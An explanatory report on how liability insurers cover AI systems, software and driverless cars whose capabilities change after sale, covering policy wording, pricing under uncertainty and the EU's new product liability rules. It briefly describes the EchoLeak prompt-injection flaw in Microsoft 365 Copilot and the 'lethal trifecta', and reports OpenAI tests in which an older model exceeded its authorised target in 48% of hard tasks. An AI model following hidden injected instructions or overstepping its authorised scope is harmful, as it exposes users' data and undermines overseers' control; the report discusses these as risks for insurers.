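# Insuring products whose capabilities change after they are sold

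## What liability insurance covers, and how a product can change after it is sold

Liability insurance pays the damages that a person or firm owes to others, and usually the cost of defending the case, in return for a fee agreed in advance. Businesses buy it because one lawsuit can cost more than they own. They often have little choice, because business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they are insured, as the Washington research institute CSIS notes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

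The insurer sets the premium from what it knows about the product on the day the policy starts. This works well enough for a ladder, which changes little over a year. But makers alter software, driverless cars and AI systems after sale, customers modify them, and outsiders find new ways to abuse them, while the premium stays the same.

Insuring such products is mainly a technical problem, but some of the interest in it is political. CSIS describes insurance as a long-standing private regulator in the United States, citing the fire insurers who in 1896 founded the association that still drafts much of the country's fire code. Insurers could play a similar role for advanced AI only if they can insure it, which depends on how their contracts work and how the product changes while a contract is in force.

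### One simple policy

An imaginary firm makes temperature controllers for bakery ovens and sends them new software over the internet. It pays a $40,000 premium for a policy that runs from 1 January to 31 December 2024 (the policy period). The policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $5 million. The deductible, the part of a loss that the firm bears itself, is $50,000.

If a controller starts a fire and the firm owes the bakery $700,000, the firm pays the first $50,000 and the insurer pays the other $650,000. If the fire spreads down the street and the firm owes $8 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million and the firm has to pay the rest. If the firm can't, it goes bankrupt and some victims go unpaid.

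Most of the policy is standard wording, and the two sides adjust it with endorsements, which are clauses that widen, narrow or remove cover. Insurers have begun to use endorsements to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies. The insurer also buys reinsurance, which is insurance against its own losses. It might cover the first $1 million of any claim itself and pay a reinsurer part of the premium to cover the rest. The baker doesn't deal with the reinsurer, but an insurer that cannot get reinsurance for some kind of loss will be slow to sell much cover for it.

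The policy expires at the end of December, and the firm and its insurer negotiate the next one. Renewal is the insurer's regular chance to account for whatever has changed.

### Which year's policy pays

Suppose the firm renews its liability policy every January. In November 2024 it sends out a faulty update. In March 2025 an oven overheats and a bakery burns down. The bakery's owner claims against the firm in February 2026. The firm has held three policies, and which one covers the claim depends on their wording.

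An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the claim is made later. Under that wording, the 2025 policy pays because the fire was in 2025. PropertyCasualty360 (2023), an insurance trade publication, gives a similar example in which a policy running from June 2001 to June 2002 covers an event within those dates, whenever it is reported.

A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy period, so here the 2026 policy pays. Claims-made policies normally carry a retroactive date, however, and the insurer owes nothing for events before it. Policies differ on which event must come after that date. In the claims-made form of general liability insurance, it is the injury or damage, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works. A retroactive date of 1 January 2025 would then not affect the firm's cover. In policies for professional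 mistakes, it is usually the mistake itself. The same retroactive date would then leave the firm without cover, because the bad update went out two months earlier. PropertyCasualty360 therefore advises buyers to set the date at the start of their first claims-made policy, or at the start of the one now expiring.

The 2024 policy does not pay under either wording, although the firm made its mistake in 2024. The company that insured the firm on the day of the update keeps its premium, and the insurer on a later policy, which may be a different company, bears the consequences.

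The definition of "claim" in a claims-made policy can determine which year's policy covers a loss. The American Academy of Actuaries (2017) gives the example of a medical incident on 1 July 2002. A policy for 2004 could cover it if that policy accepts notice of a potential claim. If the wording counts only a third party's demand for money, a policy for 2008 could cover it instead. Either policy's retroactive date must be no later than the day of the incident.

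A firm that closes, or stops buying claims-made cover, may still face claims. Insurers deal with this through an extended reporting period, or "tail", during which claims can still be made under the old policy. The basic version is narrow. IRMI explains that under the general liability form it adds nothing to the limit, gives way to any later insurance that applies, and requires the injury or damage to have happened before the policy ended. That last requirement is reasonable for most products, but it could leave the oven firm without cover. Had the firm shut down in December 2024, its faulty software would have stayed in the ovens, and the fire of March 2025 would have happened too late for the tail to cover it.

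### The policies involved

Five kinds of policy matter for products of this sort:

- General liability covers injury to people and damage to property from the running of a business, such as a visitor's fall in the showroom.
- Product liability covers injury and damage that a firm's products cause once they have left its hands, and American insurers often sell it as part of general liability.
- Technology errors and omissions covers customers' financial losses when a technology product or service fails to do its job.
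- Cyber covers break-ins, stolen data and outages, including the firm's own costs and often claims by others.
- Directors' and officers' covers a company's managers when shareholders or others sue them over how they ran it.

Errors-and-omissions and directors' and officers' policies are typically claims-made, as the insurance vendor Hourly notes, while general liability is more often written on an occurrence basis. One bad update can therefore trigger some policies based on when a claim is made and others based on when the harm occurs.

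It can also be hard to tell which policy should cover a loss. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They point out that a legal citation invented by an AI system looks like professional negligence, a poisoned data source looks like a cyber intrusion or a technology error, and a fake video of an executive looks like crime. This difficulty exists even if the product never changes after sale, but change makes it worse because the firm chose its policies to suit what the product did at the time.

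### Four sources of change

Capability change after sale means a change in what a product can do, or be made to do, after the customer has it. This includes cases where the product's range of possible uses grows even though nobody has modified it. The change can come from four sources.

The seller may update the product. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a new model and announced that it would reach all users on the main paid ChatGPT plans within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6% of a set of computer-operation tasks at about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each. OpenAI also tested whether the models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. The older model, run without the commercial product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the new one never did. An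 update can therefore add abilities and remove a hazard on the same day, and an insurer that heard only about the new abilities would probably misjudge whether the risk had risen or fallen.

The product may also learn from the customer's data, or the customer may adapt it. For example, anyone can download the weights of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of them. Before the edit, the model repeated itself until it hit a length cutoff on 93% of the problems in a 500-question mathematics test. Afterwards, this fell to 33.1%, and the model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. But Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model already scores 44 to 52% with its "thinking" mode off, which is the default. The edit repaired one mode and added little new ability. Still,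 outsiders changed how a released product behaves without needing its maker's help.

Customers can adapt a model by building software around it, without changing the model itself. This software, called a harness, gives the model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source harness, ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 in it and reported a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model's listed score is 30.16%. How much of the higher score is due to the model is debatable, but this may not matter much to an insurer, because the customer uses the model and harness together.

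A product can also have abilities from the start that someone discovers only later. OpenAI's staff were puzzled in July 2026 when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the same puzzle games. They found that the official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. They switched on two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI made this discovery itself, but both settings were open to outside developers, any of whom could have made it first.

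Last, the product's surroundings may change. Leung and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. It allowed a type of attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page and the assistant follows them when it reads the text. EchoLeak needed no click from the victim. Its discovery could change a customer's risk even if the customer kept using Copilot in the same way.

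New connections have a similar effect. Leung and colleagues describe what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: a system is open to this kind of attack when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An assistant might read a company's files and incoming mail but be unable to send anything out. If the company then connects it to a messaging tool, the assistant meets all three conditions. The seller has shipped nothing new, and nobody is likely to tell the insurer about the change.

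### Two things that look similar

Asbestos is the insurance industry's standard bad memory, and it is tempting to file AI next to it. Builders and shipyards used the mineral for decades. The diseases it causes can take decades to appear, and insurers ended up paying claims under occurrence policies that they had sold a generation before. But asbestos board on a wall in 1955 was as dangerous then as it was in 1985. Knowledge changed and the product did not. Lawyers and insurers speak of a latent defect, a fault that is present from the start and comes to light later. Software has these too. A program that has miscalculated doses since the day of sale is a small asbestos case, with no capability change in it. (Whether the law treats a product as defective is a separate matter, with its own tests.)

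The distinction is less clear for discovered abilities and new attacks, because the discovery itself raises the risk even though it could seem that here, too, only knowledge has changed. Asbestos fibres harmed people whether or not anyone understood them, and insurers misjudged a hazard that was there throughout. A hidden weakness in an office assistant harms hardly anyone until somebody learns how to use it, so an insurer could judge the hazard correctly in January and be wrong by June.

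Products also change after sale through wear and tear, as when brake pads thin and seals dry out. Engineers can measure the rate of wear, so an insurer can allow for the age of a fleet before the policy year begins. The nearest AI equivalent is model drift, the silent loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from a model's training data. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured against drift since 2018, according to Leung and colleagues. Drift is perhaps the easiest of these changes to insure, because a customer can keep measuring accuracy and see it fall. It is still less regular than wear, because it depends on events outside the product rather than hours of use.

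### How much can change within one policy year

The ARC-AGI-3 test gives a sense of how quickly AI capabilities can change. Players are given games on a grid of coloured cells, without instructions or a stated goal, and their scores depend on how few actions they need compared with humans. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026.

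ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, the plain harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% on that setup, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, the two scored 99.9% and 100%. A firm that bought an annual policy on 1 March 2026 would still have had more than three months of cover left at that point.

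ARC Prize describes its puzzle-game test as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and clear goals that the real world lacks. Insurers can't estimate a claims rate from these scores, which show only how much the available capabilities changed between one renewal and the next.

These figures also come from successive models, rather than from a single system that improved from under 1% to 70.3%. A customer who downloaded a model in March and left it alone would have had the same model in November. But many customers buy a service, and the seller decides which model runs behind it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the November models as improvements across ChatGPT Work, Codex and its developer interface, names that customers already had in their contracts and perhaps on their insurance forms. If an insurer writes down "ChatGPT" in March, that name can refer to a much more capable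 model by November.

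## Pricing a risk that changes during the policy

To price a policy, an insurer starts by estimating how often claims will come and how much each will cost, and multiplies the two.

Suppose a firm sells software that opens and closes warehouse doors. Its insurer estimates a 2% chance each year that a door injures someone and leads to a claim, and expects such a claim to cost $500,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000 a year. The premium must also cover staff, brokers, taxes and profit. Insurers often account for these with a target loss ratio, the share of premiums they plan to pay out in claims. With a target of 65%, the premium is $10,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $15,400.

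On 1 July the firm sends out an update that makes the doors close faster, and injuries become three times as frequent. The annual rate is now 6%, so the expected loss rises from $5,000 in the first half of the year to $15,000 in the second. Over the whole year the insurer should expect to pay $20,000 on a premium of $15,400, a loss ratio of 130% before its own costs.

This one customer's claims would probably not alert the insurer. At the old rate the firm has a claim about once in fifty years, and at the new rate about once in seventeen, so its record for the year will most likely be clean either way. An insurer with a thousand such customers, all using the new software, would expect about 10 injuries in the second half of the year at the old rate and get about 30, which is far too many to explain by chance. But claims often arrive months after the injury, and by then most of the policies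 have expired.

Updates can also make a product safer, and then the customer overpays until renewal. If the July update had cut injuries to a third of their old rate, the loss ratio would have been about 43%. But an insurer can't count on such gains to offset its losses. Customers whose products have become safer will ask for a lower price or go to a competitor, while those whose products have become more dangerous have good reason to keep quiet and renew. This is called adverse selection, where the riskiest buyers want cover most and the insurer can't identify them.

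Insurers price much of the cover now sold for AI products without considering the model. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes technology firms buying errors-and-omissions policies with an AI endorsement, at premiums that depend on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. Insurers use the same factors to price cover for a payroll tool. Switching to a much more capable model changes none of these factors, so a firm's premium could stay the same even at renewal.

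### How much a customer's own record counts

Actuaries, who do the calculations behind premiums, rarely rely on one customer's claims alone, because a few good years may be luck. They blend the customer's record with the average for similar customers:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average, where Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Z is the credibility of the customer's record, n is the number of years it covers, and k is the number of years after which the record and the group average should get equal weight. The value of k is large when each year's claims depend mostly on luck, as with the warehouse doors, and small when customers differ a lot from one another.

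A firm that runs delivery robots will have small claims every year, so k might be 4. Suppose the firm's claims have averaged $40,000 a year for four years, while similar firms average $100,000. Z, the weight given to the firm's own record, is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5, so the insurer expects a loss of $70,000. Then new software changes how the robots move, and six months later only the latest half-year of data is relevant. Z falls to 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.11. Even if the robots do just as well as before, the estimate rises to about $93,300, and the firm loses most of the discount it had earned. If the firm makes a change this large every six months, Z will never rise above about 0.11.

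Discarding all the old data is extreme, since most updates fix small things. An actuary might instead count each earlier year as half a year, which would put Z at about 0.38. The formula doesn't determine how much of the past to keep, because that depends on what the update did. Insurers use the group average when a customer's own record is thin, but it may be no better a guide here. If the other firms run the same robots and installed the same software, their past claims are out of date too.

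### What insurers charge for not knowing

An update can leave an insurer with several conflicting estimates of the risk. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) measured how much such disagreement adds to the price. They sent questionnaires to underwriters, the people who decide whether to cover a risk and on what terms, and received 171 back from 43 companies. The underwriters priced imaginary risks. The best estimate was always a 1% chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. The versions differed in whether the experts all agreed on the 1% or disagreed widely, and in whether the size of the loss was known or uncertain, for example anywhere from nothing to $2 million.

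Their average answers imply these premiums:

| Risk | Chance and size known | Chance disputed | Size uncertain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed peril | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Disagreement about the chance alone raised the price by 19% to 54%. The underwriters were told to leave out expenses and profit, but they still set premiums far above $10,000 for even the well-understood risks. Each row is based on only 23 to 32 people.

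The same paper reports a survey of 463 actuaries, some of whom priced a warranty on 100,000 computer parts that cost $100 each to repair. They charged more when experts disagreed about the chance of failure, and the surcharge was proportionally larger for rarer failures. When parts failed independently, disagreement multiplied the median price by about 1.25 if the best estimate was 10%, 1.9 if it was 1%, and 4.5 if it was 0.1%. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance*, had found the same pattern in earlier experiments. Some actuaries showed their calculations on the form. One priced a 35% chance of losing $100,000 at exactly $35,000 when the experts agreed. When they disagreed, the actuary multiplied that price by 1.25, labelled this "Conf factor", and charged $43,750.

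Reinsurers also charged more. Their survey included a defective batch of products, and their average price for covering it was about 69% higher when its probability was disputed. Only 9% of the reinsurers answered the survey, so the researchers also interviewed some of them. Those interviewed were generally willing to cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. But they tended to refuse at any price when they suspected that "there is something you don't know that could make a difference". That description fits a forthcoming update well if the seller knows about it and the insurer doesn't.

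These surcharges could be a mistake. The expected loss on a single policy is the same whether experts agree that the chance of a loss is 1% or give conflicting estimates that average 1%, so an insurer interested only in expected profit would charge the same in both cases.

But insurers sell many policies, and one wrong estimate affects them all. Suppose half the engineers who study the warehouse doors put the annual chance of injury at 1% and the other half at 3%. With a thousand customers, the insurer still expects 20 claims on average, but it will get about 10 or about 30. Adding more customers won't narrow that gap, so the insurer has to hold more capital in reserve, which costs money. Kunreuther and colleagues accept that a cautious insurer would charge more for this reason alone.

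Competition is another reason to add a margin. Suppose three insurers estimate a firm's expected loss at $7,000, $10,000 and $13,000, and the true figure is $10,000. They are right on average, but the firm buys from the cheapest. That insurer, aiming for a loss ratio of 65%, charges about $10,800 and ends up with a loss ratio of 93%. It would have had to charge 43% more to reach its target. Economists call this the winner's curse, where the winning bidder is usually the one who made the biggest mistake in the customer's favour. None of the three insurers knows in advance that its estimate is the lowest, so all of them need some margin, and they need a larger one when their estimates differ more.

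One version of the warranty question helps separate caution from bias. In it, either all 100,000 parts fail or none do, so the insurer faces a single risk however many policies it sells. Kunreuther and colleagues reason that the price should then be the same whether or not the experts agree, unless the actuary dislikes ambiguity. The median price rose from $1.22 a part to $11.11 when the experts disagreed, as if the chance of failure were 11% instead of 1%. The winner's curse could justify that increase only if winning bids were routinely about nine times too low, and the questionnaire mentioned no rival bidders. The increase is hard to defend, although at most 22 actuaries answered each version.

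An insurer can also add the surcharge more than once. An actuary may add a margin for uncertainty, and an underwriter who doesn't know this may add another. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries disclose their adjustments to prevent this.

A surcharge of about 50% seems reasonable when several insurers bid on a product that none of them understands well, and much larger surcharges probably contain a good deal of bias. An update can raise a firm's premium without making its product any more dangerous if experts disagree about it. Insurance Thought Leadership quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re making a similar point, that insurers end up "pricing uncertainty rather than risk" when nobody can test an AI model.

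### Berliner's nine criteria

Some risks are so hard to price that insurers won't take them at all. The usual checklist for whether a risk is insurable is the nine criteria in Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. *Ambiguity and the Insurance of Catastrophic Losses* (Doherty and Kleindorfer, 2003) cites the book for the view that insurance requires knowing how likely losses of each size are. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, applied the nine criteria to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code.

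| Criterion | What makes a risk insurable | Concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a predictable pattern | Without systematic checks, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the worst case | Bad code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and reputational damage can be large |
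| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Data are scarce, but should be sufficient in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer knows little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to verify systems and safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers losses and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes up prices, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Insurers may not offer high limits |
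| Public policy | Cover is consistent with social values | Some uses produce harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | Cover complies with settled law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

A summary of *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) lists maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the most serious problems. CSIS's account of the same assessment lists loss frequency instead of average loss, and its count of the criteria under lesser strain varies between five and six. The Geneva Association itself places all the severe problems among the first five criteria, which concern calculation, and regards the market, public policy and the law as lesser obstacles. It calls its verdicts subjective and open to debate.

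None of the nine criteria requires the risk to stay the same. The warehouse-door firm could have met all of them on 1 January and still cost its insurer twice the expected amount. The Geneva Association discusses change mainly under information asymmetry, noting that firms may modify their algorithms after deployment. In the same study, Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine adds that insurers find it hard to choose the right moment to underwrite models because the models keep learning.

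Model changes also weaken the optimistic assessment of loss frequency. Claims will accumulate as more businesses use generative AI, but they will come from a succession of models. An insurer can learn from last year's claims only to the extent that this year's model fails in the same ways.

### Driverless cars as the favourable case

The Geneva Association considers older kinds of AI more insurable because they do narrow tasks within set limits. Driving is a fairly narrow task. Insurers also have better data on it than on most AI products, because crashes are common, people notice them, and insurers have counted them for a century.

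*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes two studies in which Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers. The first covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found substantially fewer claims than for human drivers in the same postal areas. The second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for drivers in general, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with only newer cars that have modern driver-assistance systems, Waymo's claims were still 86% and 90% lower. Insurers can use these figures more directly than crash reports because insurers pay claims.

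The crash record is now much longer. Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% (841) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This implies that about 185 injury crashes occurred, or one for every 1.5 million miles. Waymo also reports 95% (55) fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which implies that only about three occurred.

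Both counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault, so they are not counts of claims against Waymo. They still give a good idea of how quickly an insurer could detect a bad update. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove roughly 15 million miles a month in its four main cities. At the average rate, about 10 injury crashes would happen each month. An update that tripled the rate would produce about 30, and the insurer would know within weeks. Serious crashes happen about once every six months. If an update tripled the rate of serious crashes but didn't change the rate of minor ones, the insurer might need a year or more to be confident that anything had changed.

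Serious crashes are expensive, and insurers can't just exclude them. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), 38 American states have rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Because serious crashes are rare, insurers have to estimate their risk from the more common minor ones, and hope that software that avoids minor crashes also avoids serious ones.

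Some in the industry still think the evidence is insufficient. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, calls Waymo's data promising but narrow. NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, wants credible loss data on frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before its members rate automated miles differently from human-driven ones. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

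Events on California's freeways in 2026 support this caution. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from them after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo then chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in five areas. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was its second freeway halt of the year.

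A very good average can conceal a weakness in one setting. Freeway driving was a new use for Waymo's cars, and millions of miles on city streets are poor evidence of how a car behaves when cones close a freeway lane. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back, so an insurer that lowered its freeway price because of those steps would have done so too early. The failures were easy to see, though, and the regulator acted without waiting for years of claims. Bad advice that an AI system gives in private conversations would be much harder to detect.

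### Charging by the mile and by the software version

In 2017 one insurer in Ohio gave a discount to owners of Tesla Model S and Model X cars with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to Korosec (2017). The discount depended on the car's equipment. Insurers can now find out when the owner uses Autopilot and which version of the software is installed.

In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade launched a policy that charges about 50% less per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) is driving (Lemonade, 2026). Lemonade uses data from the car to distinguish automated miles from human ones, and treats the installed software version as one predictor of risk. Initially, cars needed Tesla's newer hardware and firmware version 2025.44.25.5 or later to qualify. In October, Lemonade extended the policy to older Teslas with support for a specific release, FSD V14 Lite.

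Kunreuther and colleagues, writing about underground tanks, distinguish experience rating, which bases the price on a customer's past claims, from feature rating, which bases it on what the customer owns and does. A software update makes past claims less useful, but the insurer knows the new version number at once. Pricing by version is a form of feature rating, and it gives the insurer a reason to review the price on the day the software changes. The insurer still has to estimate how dangerous the new version is, at first without any claims from that version.

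Lemonade's discount shows how difficult this is. The company justifies it with Tesla's own figures, which put the reduction in crashes at 52% overall, 63% off the highway, and only 14% on the highway. Yet the 50% discount applies to every FSD mile. Customers who use FSD mainly on highways therefore get a much larger discount than those figures support, and they have the most to gain from signing up. Drivers may also use FSD mostly when driving is easy, which would make it look safer than it is.

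Tesla also sells insurance and presumably knows more about its own software than anyone else. Its FSD discount is at most 10%, according to Electrek. The two companies may start from different base prices, and Lemonade may be willing to lose money to attract customers. But Lemonade is a newcomer offering a far bigger discount than the firm with the best data, so it may be suffering from the winner's curse.

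Lemonade has promised to lower prices as FSD becomes safer. Its announcement includes no commitment to raise them if an update makes FSD less safe, although pricing based on risk requires both.

### Adjusting the price before the year is over

Insurers have three main ways to keep a price close to a changing risk.

Insurers can sell shorter policies. If the warehouse-door firm had bought cover three months at a time, its insurer could have raised the price on 1 October, and the July update would have cost the insurer about $5,000 in unpriced expected losses instead of $10,000. PYMNTS reports that the Chinese insurer CPIC already sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month. Short policies cost more to administer, and they help only if the insurer learns about the change before it renews. They also protect the customer less. An annual policy fixes the price for the year even if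 the product turns out to be worse than expected, but a firm that buys cover by the day can lose it when it needs it most.

Usage-based premiums depend on how, and how much, the customer uses the product. In some states, Lemonade bills drivers a fixed monthly amount plus a few cents per mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026). Suppose the fixed part is $40 a month, human-driven miles cost 6 cents and FSD miles cost 3 cents. A customer who drives 300 miles in a month and lets the car drive 700 pays $40 + $18 + $21, or $79. An insurer could charge to insure an AI system the same way, per transaction or per document.

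Charging by use works well when a change leads the customer to use the product more. If a new model is so useful that a firm gives it three times as many tasks, the premium grows with the exposure. It doesn't help when each task becomes three times as risky, because the premium depends only on the number of tasks. The insurer then has to change the rate itself, as Lemonade proposes to do with new versions of FSD. A policy with separate rates for freeways and streets would easily handle Waymo's freeway pause, since the freeway miles and the charge for them would drop to zero.

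The third method is re-rating on material change. Under the policy, the customer must report important changes, and the insurer may then adjust the premium. For the warehouse doors, the July update adds $10,000 to the expected loss for the rest of the year. At a 65% loss ratio, the extra premium is $15,400, the same amount the firm paid in January for the whole year. The firm would get this bill while it could still withdraw the update.

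"Material" is hard to define. The firm didn't know on 1 July that its faster doors would injure more people, so it would have reported nothing under a clause that depends on the level of risk. It is easier to apply a clause that depends on plain facts, such as a new model version, a new type of customer or permission for the software to make payments by itself. But such clauses will also require firms to report many harmless changes, and some that reduce the risk. A firm that updates its product every week would be reporting constantly, and one that buys its AI model from another company may not know that the model has changed. If reporting usually leads to a higher premium, firms will be tempted to describe large updates as small ones, or to put off updates that would have made the product safer.

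## When a change after sale makes a product defective, and who is liable

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so an update can triple injuries and cost the insurer nothing if nobody is liable for them. For a long time the law was simple because courts judged a product by its condition when it left the maker.

The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products made manufacturers strictly liable. A victim had to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between the two, but not that anyone had been careless. A manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product first went into circulation. This defence was fair to the maker of a ladder, who could not inspect it after the sale or stop the owner from altering it.

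Suppose a company sells robot lawnmowers with a sensor that stops the blades when someone lifts the machine. In June it sends every mower an update that makes the sensor react a second too late, and in August a mower sold in March cuts a child's hand. The mower was safe in March, so under the old rule the company can argue that it isn't strictly liable, even though it wrote and sent the update. The family could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

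### Europe's new rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither law. The EU corrected it in May 2026.)

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) adds software to the definition of a product. Under the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open it, this includes software that customers reach through the cloud or by subscription, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an American essay, wrongly claims that Europe's new liability rules don't apply to AI systems. The mistake may have arisen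 because the EU dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes as never adopted.

Liability under the new law depends heavily on the manufacturer's control over the product. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control when it makes or authorises a change to the product, and also whenever it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. The lawnmower company therefore keeps control even in months when it sends no updates. It may keep control after it announces the end of support, because a company that has stopped writing updates can often still supply them. Courts will have to decide how far control extends in such cases.

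Under Article 7 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after sale, they must also consider the moment when that control ended, as well as the moment of sale. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so the company can improve its mowers in October without admitting that the September version was defective.

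The old defence, that the defect arose after sale, survives in Article 11(1)(c). But Article 11(2) removes it when the defect comes from one of these causes within the manufacturer's control:

- software, including updates
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a digital service that the product needs in order to work, such as a navigation system's traffic data
- a substantial modification of the product

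The lawnmower company can therefore no longer rely on the mower's good condition in March.

Missing updates may be harder to insure than bad ones. If researchers discover in July that a stranger can start the mower over the internet, and the company sends no fix, it may be liable for an injury in August even though it has done nothing since March. According to the recitals, the Directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that sends none is liable if the product becomes defective as a result. The company owes the victim no less because a hacker was involved, but it may owe less if the victim was negligent, for example by not installing a fix the company had supplied.

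Companies will also find it harder to deny knowing about a weakness. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting one, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Although a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires these reports, they show by what date the manufacturer knew.

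The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. Under the Directive's recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. Easier proof raises an insurer's expected claim costs, just as a more dangerous product would. If one injured person in ten could prove a defect under the old law and three in ten can under the new one, the expected cost of claims triples even if the product is never updated.

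### A defence that remains

Manufacturers also have the development risk defence, under Article 11(1)(e), which applies when the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Product Law Perspective, a law blog, makes the common error of telling companies that they cannot use this defence for defects in software under their control. Article 11(2) makes an exception only to "paragraph 1, point (c)", the defence that the defect arose later, so software makers keep the development risk defence in point (e).

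The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect becomes harder to use when the company can still update the product after sale. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't plead that its own engineers hadn't read the relevant paper. Suppose a mower is sold in March with a software flaw that nobody could have discovered then, and a university publishes a way to find it in June. The company has a good defence for an injury in May, but probably not for one in August, because by then it could have sent an update. The article refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, so a company might argue that ignorance in March is enough. But the recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, which favours the victim.

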